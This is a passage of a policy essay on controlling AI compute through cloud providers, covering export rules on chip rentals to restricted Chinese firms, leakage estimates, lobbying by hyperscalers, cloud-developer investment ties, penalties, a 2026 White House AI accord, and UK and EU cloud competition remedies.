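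Researchers have shown that this is possible at a modest scale. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers on three continents. It used about a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass:

6 × 10¹⁰ weights × 10¹² tokens = 6 × 10²² FLOP

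In 90 days, the Beijing company's thousand rented chips would supply about 50 times the computing used to train INTELLECT-1. A distributed run ten times the size of INTELLECT-1 would need a fifth of that supply. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is 167 times INTELLECT-1's total, and estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 exceed 10²⁶. Large developers can train across several sites more easily than a restricted customer with scattered rentals, because they control fast private networks between their sites, which such a customer usually lacks.

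Training methods that need less compute are a bigger problem for controls. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 but has slower links to other chips. The Beijing company's rental comes to 2.16 million chip-hours, about three quarters as many. A company that rented 757 H100s for a year, just below the November threshold, would have 6.6 million chip-hours, enough for two such runs.

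DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, so a newcomer would need considerably more. V3 is also well behind the leading models of late 2026, though it was strong for its time. A threshold that lets a restricted company repeat V3's training run twice a year cannot be meant to stop all models of that kind.

Better methods don't remove the demand for chips, because a developer that halves the cost of a model can use the savings to train a better one. For example, if the smuggling report is true, DeepSeek went to great trouble to get thousands more of the fastest chips, even though it is the company best known for low-cost training.

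### A leakage calculation

Leakage occurs when restricted customers use compute that a control does not reach in practice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that supervised firms hold 80 per cent of the world's compute and turn away every restricted customer, and that these customers want 2 per cent of the total. The remaining 20 per cent is ten times what they want, so leakage could happen easily.

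share of the remainder needed = barred demand ÷ (1 − coverage) = 2% ÷ 20% = 10%

If barred customers want 2 per cent of all computing power and 80 per cent of the total is supervised, a tenth of the unsupervised remainder would meet their demand. With 95 per cent supervised, they would need 40 per cent of the remainder. Above 98 per cent, the remainder would be too small to meet their demand, even if every unsupervised chip were available to them.

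Most chips already have users. Suppose the world has 10 million chips, 40 unsupervised operators hold 50,000 each, and barred customers want 200,000 in total. Those customers' access depends on how many of the operators' chips are free and whether the customers need them in one place.

| Situation among the 40 operators | Free chips | Most free at one operator | What barred customers get |
|---|---|---|---|
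| All chips are free | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | All 200,000 |
| 98 per cent are booked | 40,000 | 1,000 | 40,000, a fifth of what they want |
| All are booked | 0 | 0 | Nothing at first |
| All are free, but one customer needs 200,000 linked chips | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | No cluster above 50,000 |

A fully booked market delays barred customers more than it shuts them out. If the contracts last five years and their end dates are evenly spread, 400,000 of the 2 million chips come up for renewal each year. Barred customers willing to outbid everyone else could get their 200,000 in about six months. The customers they displaced are not barred from the supervised firms and could move there if those firms had room.

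There are signs of such competition in the real market. Strong demand in South-East Asia has led to higher prices, longer contracts and larger advance payments, according to 24 Chasa's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* predicts that Chinese customers for Nvidia's newest chips will face limited allocations and sometimes queues. The Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned compute for five to seven years, so in some data centres others would have to outbid them.

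The need for one large cluster is a stronger obstacle, since 40 free blocks in 40 cities can't be used as a single cluster. But a barred customer can ask an operator to build one. Aolani planned to build ByteDance a cluster worth about 25 times Aolani's existing hardware. Such a project is limited by the operator's access to chips and money, so Nvidia's halt on shipments and the bankers' retreat mattered more than the size of Aolani's existing sites.

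With real figures, the calculation looks only slightly less alarming for the supervisor. The five hyperscalers own 71 per cent of AI compute, which leaves about 5.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Chinese demand for 1 million H100-equivalents would take up about 17 per cent of that remainder, or nearly a quarter after subtracting the chips that Chinese companies and xAI own. Both percentages falsely assume that the five hyperscalers rent nothing to Chinese companies.

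### Through the largest firms or around them

Restricted customers have used both the largest cloud providers and smaller ones. Oracle is one of the five hyperscalers, and 24 Chasa describes it as a main supplier to ByteDance in South-East Asia. Its cancelled contract with Tencent was also the largest of the five deals in the earlier table. The smaller providers are Aolani, Nscale and the Japanese provider. Nobody can calculate the split between the two groups because the best-informed firms won't disclose it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

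The large firms' rentals to Chinese customers were legal, so they are poor evidence that those firms would break a ban. The rentals do show that a large American provider does not turn away Chinese customers merely because the US government would prefer it to. When officials raised their concerns directly, Oracle reportedly gave up a $7 billion contract. That fits the argument that governments can act quickly through a few big firms, as long as they know about the contract and are willing to ask.

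The alleged chip smuggling mostly bypassed the largest cloud providers. A customer that rents chips from Oracle or Google never takes possession of them, so it cannot ship them to China. The main public allegations involve Megaspeed, a neocloud, and executives at the server maker Supermicro. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of an alleged plot by the Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

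The balance between the two routes may already be changing. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand for Malaysian data centres to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China (The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*). Operators that want to keep serving large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS could use their applications to count the biggest rentals and identify the operators, which no outside researcher has been able to do.

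## The argument that a few large firms make control harder

Oracle's reported decision to drop its Tencent contract under pressure from US officials looks like a success for a government that has only a few firms to deal with. But the officials had no clear rule to cite, and a company as large as Oracle might have refused. The argument that concentration makes compute controls harder has four premises:

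1. Governments depend on the largest providers for information about AI computing and for computing power of their own.
2. A few large firms can organise against a rule more cheaply than many small ones.
3. The largest providers build AI models themselves or own stakes in firms that do, so no independent party stands between the developer and the regulator.
4. Cutting off or heavily penalising one of these providers would hurt so many users that the threat is hard to believe.

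The argument that a few large firms make control easier fails if any of its five premises is false. The four premises of the argument that they make it harder are separate reasons for doubt, so a government that can answer three of them may still have trouble with the fourth.

### Governments need what these firms know and sell

A government needs to know what cloud firms can do before it can write a sensible rule for them, and the firms know this best. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms identify their foreign customers. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, replied that providers lack the technical ability to tell what customers use large amounts of computing power for (BSA, 2024). Heim and colleagues had written a month earlier that providers could probably develop ways to recognise large training jobs.

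Both claims could be true, since one concerns existing products and the other what providers could build. A department with few engineers would still have struggled to judge how much work it would take to get from one to the other. The 2026 experiments, in which researchers recognised undisguised training with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy, support Heim and colleagues, but they came two years too late to be cited in the comments.

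A government can also force companies to answer questions, and this is easier when there are few of them. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to describe their partnerships with each other. FTC staff published the findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Five orders were enough to cover the largest partnerships, but a year's delay can leave such findings out of date. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so a year-old account of its chips could cover only about a quarter of its current computing power.

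Governments also rent from the firms they regulate. In 2022 the US Defense Department divided a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A customer this large can demand customer checks or security measures as a condition of the contract, without waiting for a new law. But it has most of this bargaining power before it signs, because once its systems are running on one firm's cloud, moving them could take years.

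### Who pays to fight a rule

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way against large ones. If a campaign stops a rule, every firm under the rule benefits, including those that paid nothing, so each would rather leave the bill to the others. A firm will pay for the whole campaign only if its own expected gain exceeds the cost:

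firm's share × saving to the industry × chance of success > cost of the campaign

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would cost cloud firms $400 million and that a $10 million campaign has a one in four chance of stopping it. The campaign's expected benefit to the industry is $100 million. If the industry has five equal firms, each can expect to gain $20 million, so any one of them would pay for the campaign even if no other firm helped. If it has two hundred, each can expect to gain only $500,000, and more than twenty would have to split the cost for the campaign to be worthwhile. The people the rule protects have even less reason to organise, since each has a tiny stake in it.

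The comments on the 2024 proposal fit this theory only in part. The large firms did object. Amazon's cloud business warned that the checks could drive customers to foreign providers (Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft wanted the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

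But smaller firms organised too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which represents many small and medium-sized companies, filed about 40 pages of comments (i2Coalition, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). Friedman reports that the department received nearly 500 comments in all. Olson's problem is much smaller when a trade association already exists, because sending one more letter takes little effort from its members.

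The largest firms' main advantage may be access to policymakers. In December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and leading members of Congress while Congress was considering a bill that Nvidia opposed, and few small cloud firms could arrange such meetings.

### What the industry asked for

CCIA (2024) and ten other trade associations argued in a joint letter to the department that criminals would give false names, that foreign customers would trust American clouds less, and that providers don't readily have information about how customers train AI. For the first point, they cited a study by a presidential advisory committee made up of industry executives, so the study was less independent than it might seem. However, the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), which is not an industry lobby, also pointed to the weaknesses of identity checks as a way to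 deter abuse.

The objection about false names is convincing when a hacker rents one server with a stolen credit card, but much less so when a company wants a thousand chips for 90 days, because the provider will want to know who is paying.

BSA did not reject customer checks altogether. It said they could play an important role if they concentrated on the most capable models, and proposed that:

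- reports on AI training should apply only to foreign customers with access to a very large amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ FLOP;
- customers should be able to start work before the provider had verified their identity;
- providers should keep records for 90 days instead of two years;
- the rule should clearly exclude managed platforms as well as model services.

Under this version, the government would have learned about a handful of enormous projects but not about the Beijing company's thousand chips. A customer could also have avoided the checks by training on a managed platform.

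Large firms may want some regulation. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and business, argued in 2023 that customer checks would strengthen the large cloud providers, which already handle complicated rules for their banking customers. It said that Microsoft and OpenAI had been promoting these checks. On this view, concentration makes a rule easier to pass and more likely to suit the firms it covers.

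### What happened to the rules

The Commerce Department never finished the 2024 proposal. The comment period closed at the end of April, almost nine months before the Biden administration left office, and Trump then revoked the order behind the AI reports. Lobbying or the work of answering 500 comments in an election year may have slowed the department down. The sequence of events is consistent with either explanation.

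The same difficulty arises with the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025. Nvidia fought it, and Huang was still citing it as an example of bad policy in December 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. The Trump administration dropped the scheme, but its AI adviser, David Sacks, already favoured selling more American chips abroad and may have needed no persuading. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the official notice gave no details.

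A third case shows that timing can be a misleading guide to the influence of lobbying. In October 2025 the National Foreign Trade Council, whose board includes Oracle and Amazon, asked Trump to suspend a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms (Reuters' *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports* (2025)). The government suspended the rule the next month as part of a trade truce with China, which had also strongly objected to it.

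Big firms also oppose each other. The bill that brought Huang to Washington, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because they wanted the chips. The White House sided with Nvidia, and the measure stayed out of that year's defence bill. The cloud firms still got part of what they wanted, because the export rule of January 2026 allowed sales to China only if American customers did not have to wait longer. Olson's calculation assumes that all the firms want the same outcome, but in this market they often don't.

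### The rule that passed anyway

The 2026 remote-access rule is the best evidence against the second premise. Cloud firms stood to lose large Chinese customers, and Nvidia stood to lose sales to the data centres that served them. BIS issued the rule anyway and made no exception for data centres that American companies run.

The circumstances were unusual, though. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the rule appeared during a scandal at Nvidia, the week after Huang stepped down. He had personally lobbied Trump to loosen restrictions on chip sales to China. The rule also had backing from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which carry more political weight than an export-control office.

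The rule also benefited American cloud firms by exempting them from the five-country licence. The firms clearly have no veto, but the government may find it harder to impose such a rule on a chip industry that is politically stronger and gets nothing in return. Companies can also still press for changes while BIS takes comments.

### Cloud firms that own part of their customers

The FTC report describes cloud firms with much closer ties to AI developers than an independent intermediary would have. It covers three partnerships, with dollar amounts taken from public sources and many of the terms taken from confidential documents.

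| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's commitment to buy the investor's cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments total $24.3 billion, and much of the money comes back to the investors as payment for computing power, which the FTC calls circular spending. One cloud firm wrote in an internal document that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

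The investors also received rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, influence over the developers. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one agreement gave the cloud firm advance notice of important decisions.

A stake makes a cloud firm less willing to act against its customer. Suppose a provider makes $1 billion a year in profit by renting chips to a developer and also owns 10 per cent of it. The developer is worth $200 billion, and a year's suspension would reduce that by a fifth:

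lost profit on rent + lost value of the stake = $1 billion + (10% × 20% × $200 billion) = $5 billion

A provider without a stake would lose only the $1 billion in rent. If the chance of getting caught is the same, the penalty for ignoring a violation has to be five times as large to make the part-owner act as it does for a provider without a stake. These figures are invented, but shares in leading developers are now valuable enough for the stake to matter more than the rent.

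The same partnerships give cloud firms better information than an ordinary provider would have. At least one firm could see its partner's weekly revenue figures, and at least one partnership let the two companies place engineers in each other's teams. One cloud firm described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. Such a firm may know about a training run long before it starts. A regulator should therefore require specific records, such as chip-hours and planned clusters, rather than ask for the provider's opinion of its partner.

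Some cloud firms have the opposite motive. The FTC points out that each of the three investors also builds its own AI models, and one noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. A provider might welcome a regulator stopping a competitor's training run. Developers have also spread their work across more clouds since the study, so a regulator can compare several sets of records.

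The report is good evidence of a conflict of interest, but it does not show whether cloud firms act on it, for example by hiding a partner's activities from a government. The staff did not assess the effects on competition and made no finding of illegal conduct. Their evidence came from only five companies and ran up to September 2024, and the published version leaves out confidential details. Two of the FTC's commissioners partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

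### Training on one's own chips

The third premise is strongest when the provider and the developer are the same company. In self-supply, a firm trains models on chips it owns, so there is no contract, bill or customer to check. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly work this way. At the end of 2025 they used about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents used by the five leading developers, or 52 per cent. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, rented computing power partly from their own shareholders.

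Rules that apply to the developer or the chips can still cover self-supply. The table compares four ways of training a model above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming the developer then offers it in the European Union.

| Who trains, and where | Cloud customer to check? | US export rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, on its own chips in Virginia | No | No licence or report | Applies to Meta |
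| Meta, on its own chips in Malaysia | No | No licence, but the supplier reports shipments monthly | Applies to Meta |
| A Beijing company, on its own chips in Malaysia | No | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Applies to the company |
| A Beijing company, on rented chips in Malaysia | Yes | Licence needed above 12 million aggregate TPP | Applies to the company |

Export controls work well against self-supply by companies that the United States wants to keep from getting chips, because exporters need government permission before shipping to them. The controls don't cover an American company that trains its models in the United States. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have filled part of this gap by requiring owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity.

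The European rule applies whoever owns the chips. Its weakness is that developers count their own FLOP, and a developer that owns its chips has no cloud bill to check the count against. A government can still estimate the size of that developer's cluster from its electricity use and the chipmaker's sales records, but it would need access to the company to find out how much of the cluster's computing went into one model.

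Heim and colleagues propose giving a firm's internal computing division the duties of a cloud provider. This would create the missing records, but they would not be independent of the firm.

### Penalties that would hurt the customers

A government could hardly order one of the largest clouds to shut down. Amazon had 26 per cent of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026. If it shut down, the other firms would need about 35 per cent more capacity to take on its customers. If the market were instead split equally among two hundred firms and one closed, the others would need only about 0.5 per cent more.

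Spare capacity on that scale doesn't exist, and moving to another cloud is slow. The FTC quotes Amazon telling investors in October 2024 that almost everyone had less AI capacity than customers wanted. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still going on 17 months later. Hospitals, banks and transport systems also depend on these clouds, so a shutdown would harm many people who had broken no rule.

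This is a good reason to doubt the threat of closure, but governments have other penalties. Fines leave the service running, although they have to be very large. Amazon's share of the market works out at roughly $44 billion for the quarter, so a $1 billion fine would equal about two days of its cloud revenue. The EU AI Act deals with this by setting fines for developers of general-purpose models at up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Governments can also punish individuals. BSA asked the Commerce Department not to include criminal penalties in the 2024 rule, which suggests its members took them seriously.

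A limit on growth may be the most useful penalty for a large provider, and it has a precedent in banking. Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The limit lasted until 2025, and existing customers kept their accounts.

For a cloud firm, the equivalent would be a ban on new AI chips. World AI compute tripled in 2025. If a firm started such a year with 25 per cent of the world's AI compute and could add none, it would end with about 8 per cent, and its existing customers would keep the chips they use. The ban would still hurt people waiting for new capacity, so a government might hesitate to use it during a shortage, but it is a far more believable threat than closure.

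### Six signatures in one day

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 shows how easily a government can gather a few firms. Leaders of the five leading developers in the earlier ranking (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of Nvidia, which designs most of their chips, signed it at one event. No government could get two hundred firms to agree to a text so quickly.

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" asks each company to set up four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes them as:

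- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both comply while undergoing very different audits. The text says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*), but sets no date.

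Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Their companies have 45 per cent of the cloud market between them, but their signatures would have added little control over compute, because nothing in the accord's four layers requires a cloud firm to identify its customers or refuse any of them.

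The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings could produce better tests than officials would write alone. But they also give the firms a permanent forum for agreeing on what they will accept, which reduces the effort of organising that Olson thought held large groups back. If Congress decides to make the accord law, the companies will probably have a draft ready.

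### Examiners inside the company

Supporters of control through large firms have a good reply to much of this, which is that a government can watch a few firms very closely. Placing thirty full-time examiners at each provider would take 150 people for five providers and 6,000 for two hundred. Interconnected counted more than 4,000 US banks, 36 of them with assets above $100 billion, but only a handful of clouds that mattered for AI.

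The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees US national banks, keeps examiners permanently at the largest ones. They can demand documents, question staff and require changes, so they depend much less on what a bank chooses to report. Resident examiners at a cloud firm could inspect billing systems, test how the firm checks ownership, and see internal AI training runs that never appear on a bill.

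Examiners stationed inside a company can still fail to act on signs of misconduct, as they did at Wells Fargo. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners at the bank while employees were opening false accounts. The agency's own 2017 review found that examiners had known of hundreds of whistleblower complaints in 2010 and had not followed them up properly. Examiners who spend years inside a company can come to share its view of which problems matter. Rotating them helps, but new examiners take time to learn complicated systems.

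AI companies have begun to offer similar checks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories, and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could be more useful than customer checks in one respect, because they would be close to the training no matter who owned the chips.

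An evaluator who is at a company because of a voluntary pledge is in a much weaker position than a bank examiner. The examiner has a legal right to be there and answers to a public agency, while the evaluator depends on the company for access, and the company can end the arrangement. Evaluators would therefore need a guaranteed term, freedom to choose what to inspect, and permission to report serious findings to the government without the company's approval.

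Evaluators would fill a larger gap in customer checks at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI than at Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent more of their chips. Closely supervising the large firms would do very little about the thousand chips in Malaysia unless one of those firms ran the data centre.

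## Attempts to reduce dependence on the largest clouds

A government may hesitate to punish a cloud company whose customers have no alternative provider. Competition authorities in Britain and the European Union are trying to make it easier for customers to switch providers, and several governments are funding computing centres that the largest American cloud companies do not run. Neither effort is meant to affect compute controls, but both could. If switching is cheap, for example, customers can more easily leave a provider that tries to find out who owns them.

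### Britain's cloud investigation

In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) put Amazon's and Microsoft's shares of raw infrastructure services in the UK and the European Economic Area at 30 to 40 per cent each in 2024, and Google's at 5 to 10 per cent. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the three firms contribute 1,825 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, just above the threshold at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. The worldwide cloud market scores about 1,350.

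Fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider each year. The investigators attributed this partly to egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud, and partly to technical differences that make software hard to move. They also found that Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for software such as Windows Server than it charges its own cloud customers. They cleared discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending and free credits for new customers, although they thought the credits could become harmful if they grew.

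These findings had little to do with AI. The CMA noted that few customers rent AI chips and most of those are model developers, so it saw little effect on the rest of the market. Its remedies are therefore more useful to a retailer moving its databases than to a company that wants to rent a thousand chips for 90 days.

The investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the authority write binding rules for each firm. In March 2026 the board instead accepted voluntary steps on cloud services and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) lists what the two firms offered UK customers:

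- free data transfers for 180 days when a customer leaves, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon, even if the customer moves only one service;
- transfers at cost for customers that use several clouds at once;
- direct connections between the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google;
- a formal way to ask for the technical information and features that make clouds work together.

Tech Policy Press points out that these commitments are non-binding. The CMA cannot enforce them, but both firms agreed to write the transfer terms into their UK contracts, so a customer could enforce those terms. Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, told The Stack that the board's approach was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic".

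According to the CMA, by October 2026 the firms had removed transfer fees for departing customers and had begun connecting their data centres to rivals, starting with Google. The authority wanted further changes and kept open the option of a full cloud investigation. Microsoft gave the update a generous reading, welcoming it as an acknowledgement that its position in cloud did not justify a designation (The Indian Express, *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*).

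The remaining work is mostly technical. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) announces a call for evidence that opened on 19 November and covers identity and access management and Kubernetes. Identity and access management controls which people and programs may use an account. Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across many machines. *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, adds that the CMA could still act on Microsoft's cloud licensing through its software case, which is due for a final decision by 13 February 2027.

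### The EU's gatekeeper inquiries

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses rely on to reach their customers. A platform normally qualifies by its number of users. This test is awkward for cloud firms because people who use an app rarely know whose servers it runs on. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds did not meet the numerical thresholds, but the law also lets the European Commission designate a firm as a gatekeeper after an investigation.

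The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) provisionally concludes that both should be gatekeepers because of their entrenched customer bases, high switching costs and unusually large investments. It also calls their AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud. Less than a year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited part in that choice. Both findings could have been right at the time, since the market was changing fast.

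Amazon has 30 per cent of the European cloud market and Microsoft has 25 per cent, according to European Commission data reported in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Maruccia reports in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* that Microsoft complains the Commission has overlooked Google's growth, while Amazon says the extra rules could hurt Europe's competitiveness.

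CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on 30 November 2026 that unnamed sources expected final decisions within weeks. Gatekeepers must let customers move their data and must make their services work with rivals' services. The sources said Amazon and Microsoft would also face new conditions, but would not describe them. A separate Commission inquiry is examining whether the existing duties suit the cloud. If the Commission designates the firms in December, they will have until about June 2027 to comply, and a breach could cost up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

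A second EU law, the Data Act, already covers cloud providers whether or not they are gatekeepers. From January 2027, it bans them from charging customers to switch providers.

### Changing provider and adding providers

These remedies make switching providers easier but do not necessarily increase their number. heise online's *Cloud Market* reports that Amazon's worldwide share fell from just over 32 per cent in 2021 to a little under 30 per cent in 2025. But the combined share of the top three rose over the last two of those years, because Microsoft and Google gained more than Amazon lost.

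Existing customers would also have to leave in much greater numbers to change the market. Suppose that Amazon and Microsoft each start with 35 per cent, that 3 per cent of their customers leave every year for small providers, and that nobody moves the other way. That is more than three times the rate the CMA found. After five years each firm would still have about 30 per cent:

35% × 0.97⁵ ≈ 30%

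New spending matters more than this. Britain's market has grown by nearly 30 per cent a year, and at 30 per cent growth, 23 per cent of each year's spending is new. But much of that comes from existing customers, and a newcomer can win the rest only if it has data centres. The CMA found that the cost of building them is the main barrier to entry, and free data transfers do not reduce that cost.

More sellers can also mean more firms reselling the same chips. The CMA says that many companies sell managed platforms but depend on someone else's infrastructure. Dozens of new platform companies might only add a layer of resellers between a government and the users, which the government could mistake for compute spreading out.

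### What easier switching does to the controls

Transfer fees matter less to a company training a model than to most cloud customers. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is roughly 60 terabytes of plain text. At an illustrative price of 5 cents a gigabyte, moving it to another cloud costs about $3,000, while renting a thousand H100s for 90 days costs around $3.5 million. A retailer would pay $500,000 to move 10 petabytes of records at the same price. Abolishing the fee would therefore help the retailer a great deal but barely change how easily the Beijing company in the running example could move.

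Common technical standards could make more difference. If a company's software runs unchanged on any cloud, the company can resume training elsewhere in days rather than weeks after one provider suspends it, provided it has a copy of its work. A practical question for anyone writing a suspension rule is therefore whether a suspended customer keeps the right to take its data, which might include a half-trained model.

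These measures could make customers' compute use either harder or easier for a regulator to track. If using several clouds becomes easier, customers will probably do it more often, and the regulator will have to combine more records. But if the CMA succeeds in making identity systems work across clouds, the same login could appear at several providers, making the records easier to match. This would help with customers that spread their work for ordinary reasons, but much less with those that hide behind subsidiaries, because a login does not reveal who owns a company.

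The US remote-access rule of November 2026 counts linked data centres together, and it is unclear when the new connections between rival clouds would count as links. A fast cable alone probably does not link an Amazon site and a Microsoft site in the rule's sense, but a customer might link them by running one training job across both.

Of the three aims, imposing conditions on customers is the most vulnerable to competition remedies. Suppose a provider must make a customer pay for a $300,000 safety test. The customer will stay and take the test if moving to an exempt provider costs $500,000, but will leave if remedies cut that cost to $200,000. Remedies don't create this way out if the new provider must require the same test.

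These attempts don't change how much US controls cover by much as long as customers move only between Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are all under US law. Easier switching could also make it a little more practical to penalise one of them, if the others had room for its customers.

### Microsoft's cut-offs in 2025

Many European politicians worry less about prices than that Washington could order a cloud firm to stop serving them. They often cite the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection and had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The accounts are compatible but leave it unclear who made the final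 decision to disconnect him.

That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, just after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them, saying that it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. A US firm appears to have cut off an Indian customer because of a European decision, which suggests that governments other than the American one can prompt a cut-off.

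The third case is the most informative about compute controls. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records without opening the customer's files. It said the records supported parts of the report, including that the Israeli defence ministry used Microsoft's AI services and stored data in the Netherlands. In September it disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

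Microsoft could check an allegation against its own records, but only after journalists told it what to look for. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit moved the recordings within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon instead. This is roughly what one would expect when only one provider denies service, since the customer can turn to another.

None of these customers was renting a large cluster to train a model. A case closer to compute controls came in 2026, when Anthropic shut off two models after the US Commerce Secretary told it that foreign users required a licence. The shutdown also affected far more people than the Microsoft cases did.

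In April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise covers only suspension, not access to data. In June, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent, although he said this had not happened. A European government that trusts Microsoft to fight a suspension can therefore still fear that US authorities will see its data.

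### Public money for computing

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says that decisions about sponsoring domestic capacity belong to the government, which has said that the UK cannot "own the AI stack". Smaller British providers want the government to support them through its own purchasing instead. They told the CMA's investigation that public procurement puts them at a disadvantage, and some said that public bodies do not put contracts out to tender fairly.

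In April 2025 the European Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Its progress as of December 2026 is unconfirmed, so it is safest to treat it as a plan. The Commission also wanted up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 smaller "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers.

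The biggest of these machines so far is JUPITER in Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. That is roughly 0.12 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of that year. Five gigafactories would have made up 2.5 per cent of that total with chips of the same speed, or about 8.5 per cent with Nvidia's much faster B300. But the world total will be far larger by the time any gigafactory opens.

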